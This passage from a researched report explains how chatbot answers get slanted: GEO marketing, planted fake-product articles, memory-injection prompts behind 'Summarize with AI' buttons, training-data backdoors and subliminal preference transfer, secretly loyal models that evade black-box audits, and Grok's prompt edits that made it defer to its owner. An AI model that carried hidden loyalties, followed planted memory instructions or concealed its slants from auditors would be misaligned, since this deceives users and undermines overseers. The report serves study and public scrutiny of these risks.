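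I find the defence persuasive for a signed page that makes an honest case, but it fails once the sponsor pretends to be several independent voices. Cognitura calls itself a "Research & Education Platform" in a copy of the page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May. The page also carries the sponsor's label, so a careful reader can work out who paid. An encyclopedia editor who received submissions from ten such bodies could do the same and count them as one source, but a chatbot may treat them as ten sources that agree.

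Chatbots can also leave out the label when they repeat a page's content. Drop Site News asked five chatbots about the latest news on Paxpoint, another of the sites, which Clock Tower X had labelled as required. According to Correio do Brasil, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the sponsor, the Israeli government, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. A Perplexity spokesperson replied that the company provides links so that people can read the originals and reach their own conclusions.

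Users cannot trace a model's slant to text planted in its training data. Someone who notices that a model is unusually concerned about hens, for example, has no way to connect this to a batch of invented policy memos. A Wikipedia edit, by contrast, leaves a public history that anyone can inspect and reverse. CaML is open with developers, who are free to refuse, but a developer that accepts decides whether to tell users.

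## Sellers that try to win chatbot recommendations

For about 25 years, companies have adapted their web pages to whatever seemed to rank well on Google. Recipe bloggers, for example, put long reminiscences above their recipes partly because they believed Google favoured longer articles, according to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*. In 2024, Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* predicted that search engine optimization would turn into an industry that manipulates AI-generated text for its clients.

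Chatbots suit sellers better than they suit publishers. A recipe site earns money from visitors, and a former executive at the advertising network Raptive told The Atlantic that Google results with an AI response send other sites only about half as many visitors as results without one. A software company doesn't need the visit if the chatbot names its product and the user buys it.

### What GEO firms sell and charge

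Much of the work is measuring what chatbots recommend. Fabric, a firm that serves retailers, asks chatbots thousands of invented shopping questions, such as which jeans are best for casual work outfits. It counts how often the answers recommend its client and the client's competitors, then suggests changes to the client's product pages. Digitpatrox's *Can AI responses be influenced?*, a repost of an article from The Verge, also describes a firm whose AI agents write blog posts and get other sites to link to them. Two search specialists told The Verge that mentions on other sites could become all that matters, even without links.

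GEO agencies rarely publish their prices. Digital Elevator, one that does, says most credible contracts for mid-sized businesses cost $2,000 to $10,000 a month (Faveron, 2026, *AEO and GEO Pricing Guide*), though this is a seller's view of what its own service should cost. Chinese sellers offer cheaper packages on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months, according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media. The cheapest costs about $170 a month, which even a small shop could afford.

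Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031. If that rate applies from 2026, the market is now worth about $1.8 billion.

The marketing agency Growtika says on its website that it can get clients cited by AI within 60 days, but its co-founder Asaf Fybish told The Verge that he cannot promise anything about AI visibility because there is still no right way to measure it. Rand Fishkin, who runs the audience-research company SparkToro, thinks AI search gets 10 to 100 times more attention than its actual use justifies. SparkToro found that Amazon, Bing and YouTube each had a larger share of desktop searches than ChatGPT. However, these shares count a search by a business buyer choosing a million-dollar system the same as a search for a film, and The Atlantic suggests that executives who make such purchases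 are among the keenest users of AI.

### Companies that rank themselves first

The most visible GEO tactic is for a seller to publish a list of the best products in a category with its own at the top. When The Verge's reporter asked Google's AI Mode for IT service desk software, the first source it cited was a comparison of 15 products by Zendesk, which ranked Zendesk first. The answer also linked to a list by Freshworks, which Zendesk had ranked seventh. That list favored Freshworks' own product, Freshservice, listing only one drawback for it and more for each of the other nine products.

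The Atlantic counted at least 60 such lists on the blog of Shopify, which sells software for online shops, and nearly 300 by the project-management company ClickUp. Shopify's lists include separate rankings for small businesses and for people who want something cheap. Each title closely matches a slightly different question, which should help chatbots find the list.

People reading a list on Shopify's own blog can see that Shopify wrote it and discount it accordingly. A spokesperson for the design company Figma, which has at least six such lists, told The Atlantic that the lists help people understand what Figma does and how it compares with other tools. These lists become a problem when a chatbot's answer repeats the ranking but leaves out that the winner wrote it.

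The lists are clear evidence that sellers are trying to influence chatbots, and chatbots do retrieve them. It is much less clear that the lists change recommendations. When The Atlantic's reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's rankings. But Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its field, so ChatGPT might have named it first anyway.

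The recommendation could even cause the citation. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT sometimes put brand names into its search queries before it had fetched any pages. In those cases the names came from the model's training, and a search for "Shopify" will turn up pages by Shopify.

A list in which a seller ranks itself may also help its competitors, because it has to name them to look like a comparison. According to *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, by a search consultant who writes as lilyraynyc, Google now seems to separate the pages it cites from the companies it recommends, so an answer can cite a seller's list and recommend its rivals. The list may also not be cited at all. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures showing that ChatGPT cited only 3.1%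 of 3,554 pages it had retrieved.

Planted Reddit threads would be harder to trace than signed lists. AI answers often draw on very specific Reddit threads, so marketers now watch what people write about their companies on forums, and sellers have a reason to pose as satisfied customers. Readers usually can't tell whether a company paid for a glowing comment, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a planted thread changing a chatbot's answer. The best evidence on fake reviews comes from Chinese television.

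### The wristband that did not exist

Every March 15, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) accuses companies of misconduct in a televised consumer-rights gala. One subject of the 2026 gala was "AI poisoning", which in China usually means flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots repeat them.

For the programme, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". He used GEO software sold on a Chinese shopping site to write and post more than ten articles about it, including reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. China Media Project reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and that several platforms were recommending it three days later. Caixin Global describes two AI models that ranked it highly.

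The Apollo-9 case is the clearest commercial example of a changed chatbot answer, because no chatbot could have recommended the product before somebody invented it. Nobody could buy an Apollo-9, so the case provides no evidence about purchases. It was also a staged demonstration, and CCTV chose what to broadcast. A personal blog by aritang offers some independent support, reporting that a creator on the video site Bilibili repeated the trick the next day with a different fake product.

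The result is more impressive if the insider made an ordinary request for a fitness tracker, because the Apollo-9 would have been competing with real, widely reviewed brands. If the question was about quantum sensing, the Apollo-9 would have been the only possible answer.

According to the same blog, chatbots now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as a fake because news about the broadcast has displaced the planted articles. By contrast, Germain suspected that his own debunking of the hot-dog ranking had strengthened the false claim. The outcomes may have differed because the Apollo-9 became famous as a hoax, whereas few pages discussed competitive hot-dog eating among journalists.

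CCTV also investigated firms that do this for paying clients. One said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three results on almost any AI platform. Some firms also offered to feed chatbots false information about a client's competitors, according to CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international arm. These sales claims show that companies are buying the service, but not that it works. A GEO provider told CCTV that businesses all hope others will refrain from AI poisoning while they do it themselves. Nestaas and colleagues found the same prisoner's dilemma when several products carried hidden instructions.

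The broadcaster was concerned with more than protecting shoppers. China Media Project argues that officials have added "AI poisoning" to the terms the Communist Party uses for ideological threats, even though the state builds political bias into Chinese models. The danger to consumers is real, but officials can also use the campaign against it to justify tighter control of what chatbots tell people.

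### Notes in an assistant's memory

Some sellers use "Summarize with AI" buttons, which Microsoft reported in February 2026, to try to change one user's assistant instead of the web pages that every chatbot reads. Microsoft traced all 50 prompts it found behind the buttons to real businesses, including one that sells security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store a complete advertisement in the assistant's memory, with product features and selling points.

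Microsoft documented these attempts but did not measure how many people clicked the links or whether anyone's later recommendations changed. Its demonstration, which used a fictional website, did show a note saved in an assistant's memory. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who spends millions on the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical.

A company that succeeds in planting a note in an assistant's memory might still gain less than it hopes. An assistant that remembers a firm as a good source on event planning may cite its blog more often without recommending its software. But Microsoft warns that the assistant could also extend its trust to comments and forum posts on the same site. Someone else who posts there could then benefit from the company's note.

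### Products compared with politicians

A seller can often influence a chatbot more easily than a political party can. Few people other than its sellers write about help-desk software, so the sellers' product lists can make up much of what a chatbot finds. Opponents, reporters and fact-checkers would soon try to correct a false claim about a senator, but competing software companies mostly respond to one another's lists by publishing their own. Independent reviewers could correct the lists, but they depend on readers for income, and links from ChatGPT provide less than 0.5% of the traffic to Raptive's 6,500 publishers.

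The type of question also affects how easily a chatbot's answer can be slanted. Shoppers ask for the best product, which invites the chatbot to recommend one. Someone who asks about an election may only want to know where the candidates stand, and some chatbots decline to endorse anyone. Shopping questions also vary by price, purpose and year, and a seller can write a page for each variation.

Chatbot recommendations don't seem to be easy to steer simply because they concern products. A new page would probably struggle to displace a well-known camera, because thousands of pages already compare the leading cameras and their makers were famous long before chatbots existed. In the experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations depended largely on brand names, and Mohanadasan's conversations suggest that an unknown brand may not enter the search at all.

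The invented cameras that Copilot recommended to Nestaas and colleagues do not contradict this, because the researchers had directed it to their own website, so the cameras did not need to rank in search results. Fame probably protects a product mostly in the search ranking, and less once the chatbot is reading a rival's page. No one seems to have tested this on the open web with a heavily reviewed product and an ordinary search.

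Fame therefore seems to matter more than whether the subject is a product or a politician, but it does not guarantee that a recommendation is good. Chu and Hou (2026) chose skincare for the brand bias experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* because buyers cannot easily judge its quality beforehand and have to rely on reputation. A chatbot that also relied on reputation would favour established brands whether or not their products were better.

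Sellers try harder in some markets than in others. A study described in Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* found almost no sign that sellers of art and collectibles were wording their listings to suit AI readers. It suggests that sellers hold back where buyers care whether AI is involved.

### When money or health is at stake

In China, listed companies now meet GEO firms before publishing their earnings, a leading industry executive told Caixin Global. The GEO firm checks what chatbots tell investors, writes articles that support the company's preferred account and posts them where AI systems look for material. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,200) a quarter, and clients use it to bury bad news or spread damaging information about competitors.

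The firms guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about the earnings will see the tailored version. Neither side can check this, because they can't see investors' conversations with chatbots. The executive's account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence investors, but it doesn't show that the tactic changed any chatbot's answer or led to a trade. The tactic is most likely to work for a small company that few analysts follow, in the hours after it reports earnings.

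The most worrying claim in the Apollo-9 case was that the wristband could test blood sugar. A person with diabetes who trusted a bogus device's readings could take a dangerous dose of insulin. Nobody seems to have run a comparable demonstration with a false claim about a medical treatment. Microsoft found health and finance sites among those trying to enter assistants' memories, but asking to be remembered as an expert is not the same as making a false claim.

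Many people would be exposed if such efforts worked. In a survey by Which?, a British consumer group, about one in five people said they always or often relied on AI for medical matters, and one in six for finance. Which? also tested six AI tools, without looking for planted content, and found mistakes and risky advice. A dangerous answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a seller influenced it.

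In The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), an interviewee named Sturm said that most marketers use these tactics to promote their own products, because anyone who spreads lies risks a defamation suit or being blacklisted by a search engine. This is plausible for established companies with a reputation to protect, but less so for anonymous sellers. The smear services in CCTV's investigation suggest that some firms will take the risk.

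### How companies responded in 2026

After The Verge asked about self-ranking lists in the spring, a Google spokesperson said many of the searches were showing "higher quality information". On May 15, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The definition had not previously mentioned AI, according to Gizmodo. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Search marketers had been pointing out self-ranking lists in Google's AI answers since at least May 2025, PPC Land reported.

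The policy clearly prohibits hidden text and the mass production of pages that add nothing for readers. A single list that ranks its author's product first is harder to classify, since it may contain a useful comparison. That defence is weaker for a company that has 300 such lists. The policy applies only to Google Search, so a page that breaks it can still influence ChatGPT.

Microsoft says that Copilot blocks known patterns of planted instructions and separates users' requests from outside content. Both measures target commands and would not stop a chatbot from relying on a fake review. The Chinese companies have a harder problem because the Apollo-9 articles contained ordinary false claims. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot filters content in several layers and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

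Caixin Global doubts that filters will be enough and cites the finding that 250 documents can corrupt a model. That finding is about training data and has little bearing on the Apollo-9 articles, which changed answers within hours and so probably worked through retrieval.

Sellers can also pay the chatbot's maker directly. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. The advertisements appear beneath the answer in a section marked "Sponsored".

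## Developers, owners and governments that steer a model directly

The company that runs a chatbot can influence every answer by editing the system prompt or changing the model in post-training. An outside seller that wants the chatbot to recommend its product has to get a search engine to return its page and then hope that the model relies on it.

A developer can also test a slant before releasing the model. Staff can put a thousand questions to a new version, see how far the answers have moved, and adjust the training until they like the result. Fendley and colleagues point out that someone who controls the training procedure can change the model's training goal as well as its data.

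### Slants taught after pretraining

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) built models that slanted their output only when a text mentioned a chosen name. One summarising model wrote ordinary summaries of most news articles but positive ones of any article about a certain politician.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summariser to produce accurate summaries that, whenever a chosen name appeared, a second model also rated as positive. They used the second model because no flattering summaries exist to train on for a new politician or product. The rating model takes words as input, but a summariser in training produces a probability for each possible next word, so the researchers gave the rating model a blend of all the possible words, weighted by probability.

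The slanted models met the attacker's goal 20–30% better than normal ones and kept nearly the same accuracy scores. Those scores measure word overlap with summaries written by people, so a developer who relied on them would miss the slant. The slant also carried over to models that other people built from the slanted ones. However, these were all small, specialised models from before ChatGPT.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, did something similar with an assistant, Alpaca. They wanted it to behave as if every question about Joe Biden ended with a request to describe him negatively. They had another model answer such questions with the request attached, then deleted the request and kept the questions and answers as training examples. Replacing 52 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples with these raised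 the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

The table gives the share of negative answers on three topics. For the middle column, the researchers added the request to each question without changing the training data.

| Topic | Normal model | Request added to each question | 520 planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

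Answers to general questions were about as good as before. The quality of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but the researchers found the bias hard to spot without checking outside sources.

Training worked better than the explicit request partly because Alpaca followed instructions poorly. A stronger model, given the same request about Biden, answered negatively 44% of the time. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, also found that fine-tuning shifted three models' ideology much more than prompts did, but those models were small too. Today's chatbots follow instructions far better, so a prompt is probably enough for most purposes.

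Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outsider who supplies training examples, and they found that filtering the data for quality was an effective defence. In a footnote, they added that the attacker could be the developer, who might prefer steering the model through training to using a prompt, because users can extract a prompt and investigators can find it in logs.

### How far a slant spreads

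A developer who wanted a conservative or progressive model would not have to write examples on every subject. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. They scored each model as follows:

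score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

Training on one topic moved the answers on others, usually in the same direction. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. On some topics the score, which runs from −1 to 1, shifted by almost the full 2 points.

A hundred examples were often enough to shift a model's political leaning. Training Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers about gender barely changed it. In another test, partisan examples shifted the model substantially even though they made up only about 2% of the training data.

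The size of these shifts depends partly on the test. Chen and colleagues generated answers with a prompt asking for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The score measures which side a model takes when asked to take one, and a user who asks a plain question about immigration might notice much less. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and judged the results, although a separate political questionnaire found shifts in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found larger models easier to shift in this way, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a preference planted in pretraining. A developer who adds a slant at the end of training does not have to worry that later training will remove it.

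### Preferences hidden in numbers

Anyone who read the training examples in the experiments above could see what they were about, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a preference can also pass through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the lists. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often.

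In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 13% when there was no system prompt. Without the fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

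Other papers from 2026 suggest that the transfer is more robust than that. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) altered the teacher's internal calculations instead of its prompt, and reports that transfer was then more reliable and did not require LoRA. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference could pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text expressed the opposite view. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects.

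Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so a slanted model could pass its slant to a successor through data that human reviewers had approved. But a preference for one party's tax policy may not transfer as easily as a simple trait like a fondness for wolves.

### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. Unlike an openly declared bias, a secret loyalty has to be discovered before customers and voters can object to it.

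In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a secret loyalty to one politician to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views, even violently, if doing so would help that politician. They were also trained to refuse if it would help a different politician, and to behave normally with all other users. In new test conversations, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time when the chosen politician would benefit, and at most 1% of the time when a different one would.

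The researchers tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty through conversation alone. None worked for an auditor who didn't know the politician's name, even one who knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best method was to ask directly, which worked in up to 17% of attempts. An automated auditing program also failed to distinguish the loyal models from normal ones unless it had both the name and the triggering condition.

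Searching the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger gave another model 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked it to rate how worrying they were. Five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, and one of three when about 3% was. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, which made them easy to notice. Polite answers that slightly favoured a politician would probably have been rated less worrying.

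Other audits show how much an auditor's access affects what they can find. In a 2025 exercise, four teams tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in *Conflict of interest* that the team that failed could only put questions to the model. Most outside auditors have the same limited access.

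Newer methods look better but need similar access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. In a model with 52 planted false beliefs, the method picked out words such as "chocolate", which pointed to a belief about recipes. Outsiders could not use this method on a commercial chatbot, because they never see its earlier version. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested. The researchers had screened 13 and dropped the six that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough, so the result is little evidence of how well the method finds well-concealed behaviour.

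### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the best publicly documented case of an owner changing a model's political answers.

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained an instruction that shielded Elon Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said a former OpenAI employee had added it and the review process had missed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

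On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users who had asked about other topics about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Somebody had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub (statement quoted in IT-Online) and to set up a "24/7 monitoring team" (SpaceDaily).

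The July changes were official. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it replied to a user that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to the published prompt (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also instructed it to assume that some media reports are biased. In an answer from those days, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

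Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said a code update on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk had meanwhile said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". All of these could have contributed. If the old instructions were missing from the prompt on GitHub, people who checked it could not have foreseen the problem, so a published prompt can give only limited reassurance.

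A week later, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on a subject when someone asked for its opinion. According to the company, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but knew who had built it (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats this behavior as an example of what an undisclosed loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone intended it.

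The next table separates what xAI admitted from what others inferred.

| 2025 | What happened | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| February | Prompt shielded Musk from criticism | Admitted; xAI blamed one employee |
| May | "White genocide" replies | Admitted; xAI called the change unauthorized |
| Early July | "Politically incorrect" instruction | Published by xAI |
| July 7–8 | Antisemitic posts | xAI admitted a faulty update; the role of the new instruction is inferred |
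| July | Searches for Musk's views | Admitted; xAI called it unintended |
| July | Named "low fertility rates" as the greatest threat to the West | Musk had promised to "fix" the earlier answer; the exact change is inferred |
| November | Ranked Musk above athletes and Jesus | Inferred from the answers alone |

The fertility answer replaced an earlier one, "misinformation and disinformation", according to New England Public Media (2025). The last row comes from 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'*, which reported that xAI had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok. Absurd flattery is some evidence of reprogramming, but users can also coax a chatbot into it.

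The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political survey questions through its developer interface with different past versions of xAI's system prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May prompt but named the left with the July 6 prompt.

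According to a Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates to Grok's prompts had moved more than half of its answers to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

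This test is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison on X, because the reporters could change the prompt and keep the questions the same. It shows that a few sentences in the prompt shifted a chatbot's political answers within days. Editing the prompt was also imprecise, since Musk presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left. That third is only about 14 of the 41 answers, however, and some may have moved by chance.

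### Rules in China and the United States

A government can steer every developer in its jurisdiction at once. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to produce nothing that incites subversion of the state. To test for this, an official standard requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way rather than avoid politics altogether.

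These rules probably explain why DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and praises the Chinese system even in English.

The Chinese government argues that a chatbot can spread rumours, fraud and discrimination to millions of people, and the measures do prohibit discrimination and call for accurate answers. But they also protect the state from true statements, as when a chatbot gives no answer to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

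The US order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower. President Trump signed it in July 2025, and it applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain documents from vendors about how their models work and to give users a way to report biased answers, but it set no passing score for neutrality.

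There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because a government is entitled to choose what it buys, and officials who draft policy with a chatbot should know about any slant its developer added. The order also lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts and other documentation. Such disclosure would have exposed the Grok instruction of February 2025.

The objection is that the government, as the buyer, has political preferences too. When an order gives DEI as its example of dogma, vendors learn which bias the administration will look for, and a firm could respond by tilting its model the other way. Dillingham and colleagues describe how this could happen without any explicit demand. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each, and the executive branch also controls export licences and antitrust cases. Companies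 with that much at stake can work out what officials want. The bodies now able to evaluate these models for the government all belong to the executive branch, so Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent team of testers.

Both governments steer models, but China's rules are much harder to avoid. A Chinese developer cannot legally offer the public a chatbot that ignores them, while an American developer can ignore the procurement rule if it gives up federal sales. That rule could still affect private users, because a vendor that sells one model to everybody may change it for everybody to comply.

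### Advertisements and answers

An operator can slant answers for money as easily as for politics. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and said that they would not appear near conversations about politics or health. Labelling an advertisement keeps users from mistaking it for advice, but doesn't show them whether payment changed the answer above it.

Outsiders could test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by asking it the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and comparing how often it recommends that company and rivals that don't advertise. They would also need to look for omissions, since an answer can be accurate and still leave out a cheaper competitor. OpenAI could run a much better test by turning advertisements off for a random group of users and publishing how their answers compare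 with other users' answers.

The promise covers only OpenAI's own product. A shop that builds an assistant on someone else's model can tell it to recommend the shop's goods, as a salesperson would. This is harmless if customers know whose assistant they are talking to, but deceptive if the assistant presents itself as an independent adviser. The experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that the instruction could be placed in the training data, where neither customers nor the model's original developer would easily find it.

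### What counts as neutral

Developers have begun to publish their own tests of political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI published one that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with the prompts on each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI checked whether the model expressed opinions of its own, covered only one side, dismissed or inflamed the user's view, or refused without good reason. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of bias. That percentage is of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

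Anthropic published a different test the next month. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for an essay defending a Democratic policy and for one defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Although both the test and the judge were Anthropic's, Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1 (95%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

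Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

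OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface and had demanded a choice, which ChatGPT is designed not to make. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps did decline at first, but Parikh later got them to answer with simple prompts. A model could pass Anthropic's test and still fail Convovo's, because a model that favors one side can still write equally good essays for both.

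Convovo's figures do not show that either company wanted this result. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 attempts, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), so its preference depended heavily on what it searched for and read. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. The researchers also noticed extra instructions in some Grok requests but could not read them, so deliberate steering remains possible.

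Political arguments about bias rarely make these distinctions. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, mocks Vice President JD Vance because he warns that AI developers will push their politics into every answer but makes a possible exception for Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it". Vance is inconsistent, but some of the bias conservatives complain about is real. Chen and colleagues found that all four models they tested leaned left on gender and race before any manipulation, and GPT's choices in the midterm races also suggest a left lean.

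Part of the dispute is about whether neutral means balanced or accurate. In June 2025, a user got an answer from Grok that right-wing violence tends to be more deadly. The answer favored one side of a charged subject and had research behind it. A developer that wanted balance would have the chatbot present both parties' views, while one that wanted accuracy would keep the answer and add the studies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that training can reduce a model's political bias without changing its beliefs, which suggests that developers can remove slanted language and keep the facts. They would still have to decide which claims are facts, and the US order leaves that decision to the vendor and the agency.

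The test results may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work arguing that political audits pick up sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If the auditor comes across as a progressive academic, the model's answers may lean further left than those it gives a conservative voter. Auditors could check this by repeating each question with different descriptions of the user and reporting both the range and the average of the answers.

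## Whether slanted answers change what people think, choose and vote

A slanted answer can influence only the people who read it, and surveys differ widely on how many voters that could be. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, roughly four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% got news from them. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a slanted summary could reach people who never open a chatbot.

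The highest figures for how many people ask AI about elections come from the National Conference on Citizenship, a US nonprofit. Its head estimated in The Jerusalem Post that 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the same organisation in which 40% of Americans had used AI to look up election information. This much broader figure also includes people who only asked where to vote and may have read nothing about the candidates.

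Other polls found lower figures. The newsletter Anchor Change reported in June that 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Differences in subject can't explain the gap, because the question that got 9% was broader than the one that got 25%. Timing probably explains some of it, because few people study their ballot in June.

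Pollsters also differ in how they count occasional use. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% said they did so rarely, for a total of 25%. The National Conference on Citizenship's 25% is therefore believable as the share of people who asked a chatbot about a candidate at least once, but it is probably far too high as the share who rely on chatbots.

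European figures are closer to the low end. The UK AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 general election. In a Dutch survey of more than 1,000 people, described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 10% thought they were likely to ask AI for voting advice and 77% thought it unlikely.

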